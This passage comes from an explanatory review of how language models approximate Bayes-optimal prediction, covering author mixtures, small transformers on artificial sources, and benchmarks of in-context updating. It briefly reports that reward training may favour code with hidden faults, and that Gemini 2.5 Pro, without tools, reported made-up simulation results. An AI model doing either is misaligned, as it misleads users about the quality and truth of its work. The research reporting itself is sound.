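They also tried authors with shared misconceptions, where a majority vote can fail. The model could still be almost perfectly accurate if there were enough authors with different specialities and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Here the model can beat each author without a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 40% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the answers in their own field while the other writes the rest. On a test with equal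 numbers of questions from both fields, each of them scores 67.5%. A model that copies the mixture of their answers scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, because it mostly copies the specialist on each question.

### Modelling the causes of text

An optimal predictor has to predict text by the best authors as well as the worst, so it has to model what the best authors know. *The Limit of Language Models* argues that a good model of text is also indirectly a model of the world. For example, people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Some text, such as log files, tables of measurements and reports of experiments, records the world more directly, and a predictor has to model whatever produced it to reach the lowest possible loss. The essay concludes that a predictor could learn more than the most capable author in the corpus knows, because the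 texts together contain more than any one person knows.

This argument applies to the optimal predictor, and a real model can lower its loss somewhat without modelling the causes of the data. In a table of tide heights from 1 to 5 metres, given to the nearest 10 centimetres, a model that has learned only the range loses about 5.4 bits per entry. A model that can calculate the tides might lose very little, but training may not produce such a model.

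Even an optimal predictor cannot resolve a question that the corpus leaves open. Suppose two theories of physics give the same probability to everything in the corpus but predict different outcomes for an experiment that nobody has run. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the prior favoured one theory by 2 to 1, the forecast for the experiment is still 2 to 1 after any amount of such text. The corpus can also lack skills that nobody has put into words. *The Limit of Language Models* accepts that text may fit many possible worlds, but still expects that sufficiently accurate prediction would require superhuman intelligence. Other text, such as a password that follows its own hash (a scrambled version that is practically impossible to reverse), would take too much computing power to predict.

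A predictor can learn something that no author knows and still be unlikely to write it. For example, it might combine two papers and infer a result that neither contains. When it continues an ordinary article from the same period, it should still give that result a low probability, because the article's author probably hadn't worked it out.

### From prediction to rewarded answers

Turning a base model into an assistant usually still involves some training on prediction, using example conversations with good replies. This in effect changes the mix of authors whose text the model learns to predict. Reinforcement learning changes the target. The model writes answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

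If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the highest expected score comes from always giving the correct answer, whatever mistakes came before. In practice developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that model, in nats, the best trade-off is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

With β = 0.25, a correct answer's probability rises from 40% to 97%, but from 1% it rises only to 36%, so the original forecast can still affect what the assistant writes. The scores affect it too. Training favours answers that merely look right if people reward them, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warned that this could lead to code with faults hidden from the user.

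Some evidence suggests that the change of target reduces the imitation of errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, however, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for success made these models less likely to continue a pattern. But the record also left out the models' earlier reasoning, which may have made it easier to start afresh on each turn.

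Other tests show that wrong draft solutions can still mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong drafts for problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%.

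Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested also did worse when the prompt said plainly that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. This looks more like reusing the draft's steps than predicting what a weak author would write, since the prompt asked for a correct solution and said that the draft wasn't one.

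## Small models tested against a computable optimum

Researchers can compute the Bayes-optimal forecast for sequences they generate themselves, but not for natural text. They choose a family of sources and a prior over its parameters, then train a small model on sequences from that family. Each sequence comes from a source with newly drawn parameters, so the model can learn only about the family and the prior from training. They then run the model and the optimal predictor on the same new sequences and measure the difference between their losses in bits.

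The optimal predictor here is the family predictor. The model has to learn the family and the prior from examples, but it gets millions of them, so any remaining gap comes mostly from the network and how it was trained.

Most of the tested models are transformers, the network design behind current language models, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's information separately.

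Two-layer transformers predict coin flips almost optimally. Feder and Urbanke trained one on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and its total loss over 256 flips was 0.0017 ± 0.0013 bits above the optimum. They trained a second on coins with biases drawn from a uniform prior. On the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, it lost 2.293 bits more than the first over 256 flips, which matches the 2.29-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors.

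### A source with hidden pairs

In a harder task from the same study, the sequences use 16 labels, each standing for a pair (u, v), where u has two possible values and v has eight. The two parts follow separate Markov chains, so the next u depends only on the current u, and the next v only on the current v. For every sequence, the researchers draw new transition probabilities and a new random encoding, which assigns a label to each pair. The predictor sees only the labels.

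A predictor that finds the pairs has to learn only the two chains' 2 × 1 + 8 × 7 = 58 unknown probabilities, rather than the 16 × 15 = 240 it would face if the 16 labels were unrelated. With k unknown probabilities, the optimal predictor's total regret after t tokens is about (k/2) log₂ t bits, so its regret on the next token is about 0.72k/t bits. For k = 58 and t = 1,024, that gives 0.041 bits, close to the exact value of 0.038.

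The optimal predictor averages over all 259,459,200 meaningfully different encodings. Its total loss over 1,024 predictions is 27.5 bits higher than if it were given the encoding, just under the upper limit of log₂ 259,459,200 ≈ 27.95 bits.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | none | 0.038 |
| Bayesian, treats labels as unrelated | none | 0.124 |
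| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 and 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 |

Each pair of figures comes from two training runs. The two-layer models did about as well as a predictor that ignores the pairs, and four times as much training hardly helped. The eight-layer models nearly reached the optimum. They were also wider, with 26 million parameters compared with half a million, so the result doesn't show that depth alone caused the improvement. Chance also affected the results, since two four-layer models with the same design and amount of training finished at 0.107 and 0.056.

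Even the eight-layer models had a larger gap earlier in the sequence, at 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens compared with about 0.002 after 1,024. Their total loss over the whole sequence was about 9 bits higher than the optimal predictor's, while that of the two-layer models with less training was more than 100 bits higher.

### Four further tests

A model could have a low average loss on familiar sequences and still behave differently from the optimal predictor in other conditions. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what the optimal predictor would do in four further tests, then ran the trained models on the same tests with their weights fixed.

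One test breaks an assumption that held throughout training. The models had learned a source with 64 labels, in which each label stood for a pair of eight-valued parts and the encoding never changed. In the test, the researchers shuffled the labels of each source. The optimal predictor for the training family still reads every label as the old pair and forecasts the two parts separately. However long the sequence, its regret never falls to zero. It approaches

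H(u′|u) + H(v′|v) − H(u′, v′|u, v),

where H is entropy and the primes mark the next token. This is the information that a predictor loses by treating the parts as independent when they no longer are. For one group of sources the limit is 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens the optimal predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer's was 2.309, so the model was wrong by almost exactly the predicted amount.

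In another test, the transition probabilities of one or both parts changed after 256 tokens, without any signal. The optimal predictor assumes that sources never change, so it keeps mixing old evidence with new. Because its forecast is a product of two separate forecasts, the KL divergences for the two parts add up, and changing both parts adds exactly twice as much regret as changing one. After 1,024 tokens, one change had added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, so two changes should have added 0.345. The measured increase was 0.350. Any predictor that treats the two parts separately and alike would show this doubling, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of optimality. Stronger evidence is that the regrets after both changes nearly matched, at 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the optimal predictor.

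The remaining tests used a source with 64 tokens, some of which are more common than others whatever token comes before them. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence hasn't yet shown what tends to follow it, but it has shown which tokens are common, and a good predictor can use this. In one setting of this source, the eight-layer transformer saved 0.793 bits over an even forecast, while the optimal predictor saved 0.799. In a control source, different tokens' successors have nothing in common, so a good predictor should spread its probability evenly after a new token. A two-layer model's forecasts on the control were within about 0.0005 bits of even.

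When a token appears again, raising the probability of whatever followed it last time can improve prediction. To measure the value of this copying, Feder and Urbanke trained one model on normal sequences and a matching one on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn only how common each token was. When the source's tokens were independent, the model trained on normal sequences did slightly worse, as predicted, because it looked for patterns in the order that weren't there. When neighbouring tokens were strongly dependent, it gained 0.263 bits per token over the other model after 64 tokens, while the optimal predictor gained 0.262 over a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies. Both gains have standard errors of almost 0.03 bits, so the true values could differ by more than these figures suggest.

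| Test | Quantity | Predicted (bits) | Measured (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Changed source | Added regret from two changes | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| New token | Saving over an even forecast | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Copying | Gain from the order of tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The match was worse in some conditions. With shuffled labels, the two-layer model's gap was 0.209 bits after 32 tokens, compared with about 0.06 bits for larger models. The coin model trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 also departed from the optimum when a coin switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. At one point its regret was 0.174 bits lower than the optimal predictor's. By the time of the switch, the optimal predictor typically gives odds of about 2¹⁵⁴ to 1 against a bias of 0.8, and it needs roughly another 128 flips to undo them. A network that gives less extreme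 odds would change its forecast sooner. Such switches almost never occur in the training data, so training does little to correct the network's predictions for them.

### Counting with attention

No network could go through 259 million encodings one at a time, so a transformer that matches the optimum must reach the forecast another way. Feder and Urbanke's explanation starts from sufficient statistics, which are summaries of a sequence that keep everything relevant to the forecast. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. For a Markov chain whose rows of transition probabilities come independently from a uniform prior, the predictor needs only the counts of what has followed the current token so far. If there are d possible tokens and token b has followed the current one m times out of n, the optimal forecast for b is

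(m + 1) / (n + d).

With four possible tokens, a token that has followed the current one three times out of five gets a probability of 4/9. This is Laplace's rule extended from two outcomes to d outcomes.

Attention is well suited to collecting such counts. Each layer has several attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier positions and average the information there, giving more weight to positions that match. If a head selects every position right after an earlier copy of the current token, the average is the frequency of each token that came next. The feed-forward network then only has to turn the counts into a forecast, which depends on the prior. After a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips, one coin model has to produce 0.667 and the other 0.798 from the same counts.

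Forecasting takes more steps when the pairs are hidden. Labels that share a value of u or v have related successors, so a network could count each label's successors, compare the counts, roughly group the labels, and then forecast each part. Each step needs the result of the one before, which would explain why two layers weren't enough. It would also explain why the gap was largest after about 256 tokens, when the evidence has ruled out many encodings but more than one is still plausible.

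Some of the training results fit this account. With four times as much data, the gap in one two-layer run fell only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, as if the network had reached its limit. Doubling the training of an eight-layer model cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Theory also supports the general idea. In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer with M + 1 layers that computes a version of the optimal forecast from only the last M observations. For a broad class of sources, its error shrinks exponentially as M grows. But the proof relies on a special training method, so it doesn't establish what ordinary training will find.

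Feder and Urbanke present the mechanism as a hypothesis and warn that a matching loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. In the coin example, a program can get the exact posterior average from Laplace's rule by adding one to a count and dividing, without representing any probabilities for the possible biases. Two networks that make identical forecasts on sequences like those in training could work differently inside, and could then behave differently on other sequences. Researchers have to examine or alter the networks' internal activity to tell them apart.

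### Which network designs reach the optimum

Agarwal and colleagues tested small models against a computable optimum on tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one task, every sequence has a new one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs, and the model sees one pair after another. The optimal forecast gives equal probability to each output that hasn't appeared yet. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain, so its entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, too many to memorise.

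Another task uses a hidden Markov model, a source that moves among hidden states and emits a symbol from each. There were five states and five symbols. After each symbol o, the optimal predictor updates its probability for every state s:

new P(s) ∝ P(o|s) × Σ over r of P(s|r) × old P(r).

The sum updates the old probabilities for the possible moves from state r to state s, and the factor in front adjusts the result for the symbol that appeared. Each sequence begins with the source's transition and emission probabilities, so the model only has to track the hidden state.

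Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact forecasts. The average KL divergence was 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov model. These figures aren't exactly the extra loss, because Agarwal and colleagues put the model's forecast first in the formula. They report most other results as the average difference in entropy between the model's forecast and the optimal one, which is a weaker measure because two different forecasts can have the same entropy.

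A third task tests recall: the model receives 16 pairs of cues and targets, then has to give the target for a cue it couldn't have predicted. Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with three other designs. An LSTM processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Mamba does too, but the current input has more control over how it updates the memory. A plain feed-forward network receives the whole sequence at once and has neither attention nor memory.

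| Design | Mapping: entropy error (bits) | Hidden states: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the tasks require different operations. The mapping task requires only a growing record of used outputs, which an LSTM can keep. Tracking a hidden state requires recomputing every probability at each step, and the LSTM did no better than the feed-forward network on that task. Recall requires finding a stored item by its content, which attention does directly. Mamba mostly succeeded at recall but needed about 2.5 times as much training as the transformer.

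This ranking depends partly on how the researchers trained the networks. Another transformer of almost the same size had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task, about 650 times lower than the transformer in the table, so Mamba's advantage on that task may not mean much.

The more accurate transformer was trained on sequences of 20 steps. Its error rose to 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. A version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 at 50. The two networks made almost the same forecasts at 20 steps, but only the first had learned a procedure that kept working on longer sequences.

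### Choosing between kinds of rule

A predictor may also have to infer what kind of rule produced the data. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested this with one-to-one mappings of 16 symbols. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary mapping and half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15. If the first three input-output pairs fit a rotation, the odds in its favour are 15 × 14 = 210 to 1, because an arbitrary mapping would rarely fit by chance. The optimal forecast then has an entropy of about 0.06 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a predictor that considers only arbitrary mappings.

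When the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million had an error of 0.005 bits. When every sequence instead gave the numbers new random names and began with a key to them, the transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, although the optimal predictor does just as well with the key. The transformer learned to rule out outputs that had already been used but never exploited the rotations. A model with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits.

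The models could read the key, since one trained only to translate names into numbers reached 100% accuracy. But when a model had to translate a name, add c and translate back, it was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the names were arbitrary but stayed the same in every sequence, the error on the original task was 0.009 bits. The models therefore had difficulty combining a new translation with arithmetic.

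Involutions caused no such trouble. In these rules, the symbols form pairs that map to each other, so if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. A model can recognise an involution by matching an input with an earlier output, without doing arithmetic. The entropy error was about 0.01 bits even with new names in every sequence.

Dalal and colleagues also found failures with ordinary numbers. On rules of the form y = ax + b, with arithmetic modulo 17, the error was 1.11 bits for a 2.8-million-parameter model and 1.12 for a 25-million-parameter one. Different training might still succeed. The rotation models went 80,000 steps without progress before suddenly learning the task, and starting with an easier mix of examples sped this up about fivefold. The researchers didn't try longer training or an easier starting mix on y = ax + b. Still, these results limit what we can infer from the hidden-pairs task,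 where larger models and more data removed nearly all of the gap.

### Training on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* tests whether a network can learn to predict sequences from a much wider range of sources. The first experiments used binary sources in which the probability of each symbol depends on a variable number of preceding symbols. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the optimal prediction for these sources. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest transformers matched the algorithm and the largest LSTMs came close.

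The order reversed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, where transformers failed and LSTMs did best. An LSTM's fixed-size memory hurt it in the recall task but seems to have helped here. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two designs.

The researchers then trained networks on the output of random programs, following Solomonoff's idea of a prior over all programs. They used a language with seven instructions and ran each program for up to 1,000 steps. Larger networks had lower loss, and every network's loss was below the upper bound based on program length, even though the networks weren't given the programs. That bound is loose, so we can't tell from this result how close the networks came to the ideal predictor.

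Transformers trained on random programs did somewhat better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, so some of what they learned carried over. The researchers say they can't guarantee that the networks approach Solomonoff's predictor in general.

### When tasks repeat

All of these experiments except some of the control tests used a new source for every training sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the same sources recur many times in training, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each source in their study is a task with a fixed list of weights w that turns an input into a number, plus some noise. The model sees a few examples and predicts the output for another input. They varied the number of tasks in training but kept the total number of sequences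 the same.

For M training tasks, the best estimate of the weights is the posterior average over the list:

Σ over i of P(wᵢ | examples) × wᵢ.

This works well if the next sequence uses a task from the list, but badly on a new task, because it can only blend the listed ones.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers closely matched this optimum and couldn't solve new tasks. With more than about 2,900 training tasks, small transformers learned much as they would have with unlimited tasks. They did worse than the optimum on their training tasks but could solve new ones.

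Raventós and colleagues call these models non-Bayesian, but the models' forecasts may be close to Bayesian ones under a different prior, one that allows every possible list of weights. The training data don't support that prior. With 2,900 tasks and 128 million training sequences, each task came up about 44,000 times, so an ideal corpus predictor would probably have detected that the same tasks kept recurring. The models fell short of the optimum on their training distribution, and this made them more useful on new tasks not among the 2,900.

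Later work has confirmed the shift and begun to explain it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds it consistently across experimental conditions, both in regression and in a task of drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds with different causes. One arises because memorising the tasks takes longer when there are more of them, while the time needed to learn a general method hardly changes. Beyond some number of tasks, the network therefore learns the general method first. The other threshold probably reflects the network's limited capacity to store tasks and retrieve them reliably. If so, the threshold should change with the size of the network and the length of training rather than stay fixed at 2,900.

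Azizian and Hasan point out that Raventós and colleagues tested only new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Azizian and Hasan cite other studies in which models extrapolated only to a limited extent when the new tasks came from a different distribution.

### From artificial sources to text

Feder and Urbanke's sources had at most 64 symbols and their models at most 26 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. Their training, however, was easier than a language model's. Each eight-layer model for the hidden-pairs task trained on about 26 billion tokens from a single family with 16 labels, or about 1,000 tokens per parameter. A pattern in natural text may occur only a handful of times in a whole corpus, and a language model has to learn it along with many others.

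Text also lacks a known family of sources from which every document is a fresh draw. Feder and Urbanke expect models to stop matching their optimal predictor under such conditions, because no predictor of that kind then exists. Training on the right family matters even on an artificial task. Large pretrained models that were given Dalal and colleagues' involutions only in a prompt were far less accurate than the small transformers trained on them.

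Feder and Urbanke suggest two consequences for language models if the match held. A model would keep making the same kind of error on text from outside its training family, however long the prompt. After an unannounced change in the text, it would adapt only as fast as a predictor that assumes nothing changes. They tested both effects on artificial sources, but not on language.

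## How large language models update on evidence in the prompt

The small transformers that nearly matched the optimum had trained only on the kind of sequence they were tested on. A large language model trains on many kinds of text, and its prompt may contain data unlike anything in its training corpus, such as one traveller's flight choices or readings from a fictional laboratory. Its weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so it can adapt to such data only through in-context learning.

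### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

If a prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then begins "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", even without an instruction to name nationalities. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) explains this as a by-product of predicting documents. Biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts them well has to infer the kind of document from its first sentences. It makes the same inference from a list of examples. Xie and colleagues use "concept" for whatever the sentences of a document have in common. The model's forecast is then an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability given the prompt.

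The prompt is improbable under every concept, including the right one, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore compares each wrong concept with the right one. Let d be the average evidence per example against a wrong concept, in nats, and let m be the most that the unnatural joins between examples can distort it. After n examples, the odds against the wrong concept have grown by a factor of at least roughly e^(n(d−m)). This argument gives no guarantee if m is larger than d. With d = 2 and m = 0.5, ten examples multiply the odds by at least roughly e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million.

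The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the model reproduces its pretraining distribution exactly, every document comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the prompt's concept is one of those in the mixture. It also covers only the most likely answer as the number of examples grows without bound. A model that gives "Polish" a probability of 0.5 where the optimum is 0.9 could still satisfy it. So the theorem shows how prediction could give rise to in-context learning, but not how close a real model's probabilities come to the optimum after a few examples.

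Xie and colleagues also trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents of this kind, and both learned from examples in their prompts. Their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, as it does in large models.

### Forecasts that should not drift

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a test that doesn't require choosing a prior. The test applies to exchangeable data, whose probability doesn't depend on their order, such as flips of a single coin. By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as one that averages over sources of independent draws, under some prior.

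Given the same evidence, such a predictor must make the same forecast for the next item as for any later item. Researchers check this by having a model sample its own continuation, adding the samples to the prompt and asking for a new forecast. Averaged over many continuations, the new forecast should equal the original, because the samples contain no new information. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property.

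Laplace's rule has it. After 7 heads in 10 flips the forecast is 8/12. A sampled head raises it to 9/13 and a sampled tail lowers it to 8/13, and the average is

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12.

Suppose a model starts from the same forecast but goes to 0.80 after a sampled head and 0.60 after a sampled tail. Its average forecast is then 0.73, so on average it becomes more confident of heads without seeing another real flip.

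Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results from 50 of its 100 patients. A company might ask a language model to generate the other 50 results and stop the trial early if the completed data look bad. If the model's forecasts drift, the decision could depend on how many patients it generates and in what order, even though the order is irrelevant in a randomised trial.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial data sources. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts should stay the same on average as it samples continuations of the data. The models' forecasts did so on short continuations but drifted on longer ones. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian predictor's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

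The result rules out every prior over sources of independent draws, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong given their training text. People who make up "random" coin flips tend to avoid long runs, and writers often sort their lists, so the order of items in text may help predict what comes next. Even the ideal learner in Xie and colleagues' theory can respond to the order of examples, because a hidden Markov model generates the documents in sequence. This defence of the models is weaker when the prompt makes clear that the data come from a randomised trial.

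*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) examines how the order of examples in a prompt affects a model's forecasts. Transformers often change their forecasts when the same examples are reordered, but the forecasts may be close to Bayesian when averaged over the orderings. The models' forecasts were also closer to a Bayesian posterior average than to the raw frequencies, especially when there were few examples. The researchers attribute the order effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position.

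A model whose forecasts are right only on average has a higher expected loss than the optimal predictor. Suppose the optimal forecast of heads is 0.65, and a model gives 0.5 with the examples in one order and 0.8 in another. Its forecasts average 0.65, but its expected loss is 1.01 bits, compared with 0.93 for the optimum. Running the model on several orderings and averaging the forecasts would remove the difference, but would take several times as much computation.

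### Coins, film ratings and line lengths

In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues measured how far models' forecasts are from a particular Bayesian answer. They tested seven open models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the model saw 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, one flip per turn, and had to predict each next flip from those so far. The researchers compared the probability it gave to the "heads" option with the probability from Laplace's rule.

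All the models usually updated in the right direction, and the larger ones separated the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

Updating too far on the evidence can increase a model's loss much more than updating too little. After 75 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.745 for heads on the next flip. A model that gives 0.60 has an expected loss 0.07 bits above this optimum, while one that gives 0.95 is 0.34 bits above it. A larger model can therefore be better at recognising that the coin is biased but still predict the next flip less accurately because it overshoots.

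A second task separated these two abilities. The researchers fitted four types of user to a public set of film ratings and replaced the film titles with neutral labels. The model saw 50 ratings by one user, then had to say which type the user was and how they would rate another film. The researchers compared each answer with the exact posterior using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap.

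| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at inferring the type but further from the optimal forecast of the rating. Overconfidence could produce this pattern. If the exact probabilities of five ratings are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a forecast that gives each rating 0.2 is at a distance of 20, while one that puts all the probability on the most likely rating is at 60. Telling a model which type it had found most likely improved some models' rating predictions modestly and unevenly. Some distance from the exact answer was unavoidable, because the prompt gave only each type's average ratings while the exact calculation used the full distributions.

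These models had all received further training as assistants, so the overconfidence may not come from learning to predict text. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the base model's probabilities were well calibrated and later training made their calibration considerably worse.

An unrelated benchmark from December 2025 has the same name. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, adapted experiments on human perception to nine models. The tasks included estimating the ratio of two line lengths and the distance across a maze, from text, an image or both. When two cues have independent errors, the best weighted average gives the text a weight of

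(1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image),

where σ² is the variance of the errors with that cue alone. If the image errors are three times as large as the text errors, the text should get a weight of 0.9. The variance of the combined estimate is then 0.9 times that of the text alone. Equal weights would make it 2.5 times as large, which is worse than ignoring the image.

GPT-5 Mini made nearly this mistake. Its distance estimates from the text description of the maze were almost perfect, but when it also had the image, it gave the image too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the weighted average with the best weights. It could have done so without beating the Bayes-optimal estimate, because the formula for those weights is optimal only among weighted averages unless the errors follow a normal distribution. Ma and colleagues found that a nonlinear rule described Maverick's combined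 answers better.

They also checked whether models relied more on earlier trials when the image became blurry, as a Bayesian observer would. More accurate models generally did so more often, but the score measures only the direction of each change, not whether its size was right.

### When the experimenter's prior is the wrong one

Laplace's rule assumes that every bias is equally likely, but human text gives a model good reason to expect most coins to be nearly fair. Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to having already seen 100 heads and 100 tails. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it should forecast 175/300, or 0.58, and the benchmark would count the difference from Laplace's 0.745 as an error. The smaller models' caution might therefore be reasonable given their corpus. Samanta and colleagues cite Gupta and others (2025), who found that models given enough flips could approximate the exact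 posterior, and that the remaining error came from the prior rather than the updating.

The prior is a less plausible explanation for the larger models' forecasts. A record of 75 heads in 100 flips is about 6 billion times as likely under a bias of 0.75 as under a bias of 0.95. To justify still forecasting 0.95, a model would need a prior that favoured that bias by far more than 6 billion to 1, or a strong reason to doubt that the flips were independent. With long records, a test's result therefore depends less on the choice of prior, provided everyone agrees on the family of sources.

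Other tests avoid the problem. The martingale test works for any prior, but it assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Ma and colleagues calculate the weights for the two cues from the measured errors in the model's own estimates, so they need no prior over line lengths. The most direct solution is to state the prior and all the other probabilities in the prompt and choose a subject on which the corpus contains no evidence.

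### Proteins that don't exist

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) took this approach with an environment called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight invented classes of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior over classes, the distribution of each attribute within each class, and how each experiment's result depends on the attributes. The model chooses up to six experiments to identify an unknown protein's class, and states its posterior after each one. The researchers tested each model 40 times, using each of the eight classes as the answer once in each of five worlds.

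One of their smaller examples shows the calculation. There are four proteins with equal prior probability, and an experiment measures one attribute as −1.4657. The attribute follows a normal distribution in each class. For a protein called Xylocorein, with mean −0.7836 and variance 0.4302, the probability density at that value is 0.354. For Nebulase it is 0.012, and for the other two it is practically zero. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

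0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

Without written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, assigned a probability of 0.643 to Xylocorein and 0.357 to Nebulase. It ranked the two correctly, but the KL divergence of its answer from the exact posterior was 0.46 bits. With written reasoning, it assigned 0.967 and 0.033, which matches the exact posterior.

Without written reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested diverged substantially from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. The three newer models that supported written reasoning had a KL divergence close to zero when they used it in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had run. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

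The researchers also used 20 Questions, where nobody can write down the correct probabilities for every animal. So they used Bayes' rule to combine the model's judgements of single questions, then compared the result with its judgement of the whole record. Written reasoning helped here too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Poor updating greatly reduced success at the task. Without written reasoning, every model in both environments ended with a probability for the correct answer more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. Some of the weaker models ended close to 0% in 20 Questions. These figures also reflect worse choices of experiment, since a model with the wrong probabilities is less likely to pick the most informative test. With written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent in the simpler version of ProteinWorld.

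In a harder version, the attributes affect one another in ways that leave no exact formula for the posterior, so the calculation needs simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised this. But with written reasoning alone it described a simulation that it had no means of running and then reported made-up results. When it could write and run Python code, it carried out the simulation. The researchers' reference posterior is also an estimate from simulation. In one example with two experimental results, the probabilities were:

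| Protein | Reference simulation | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

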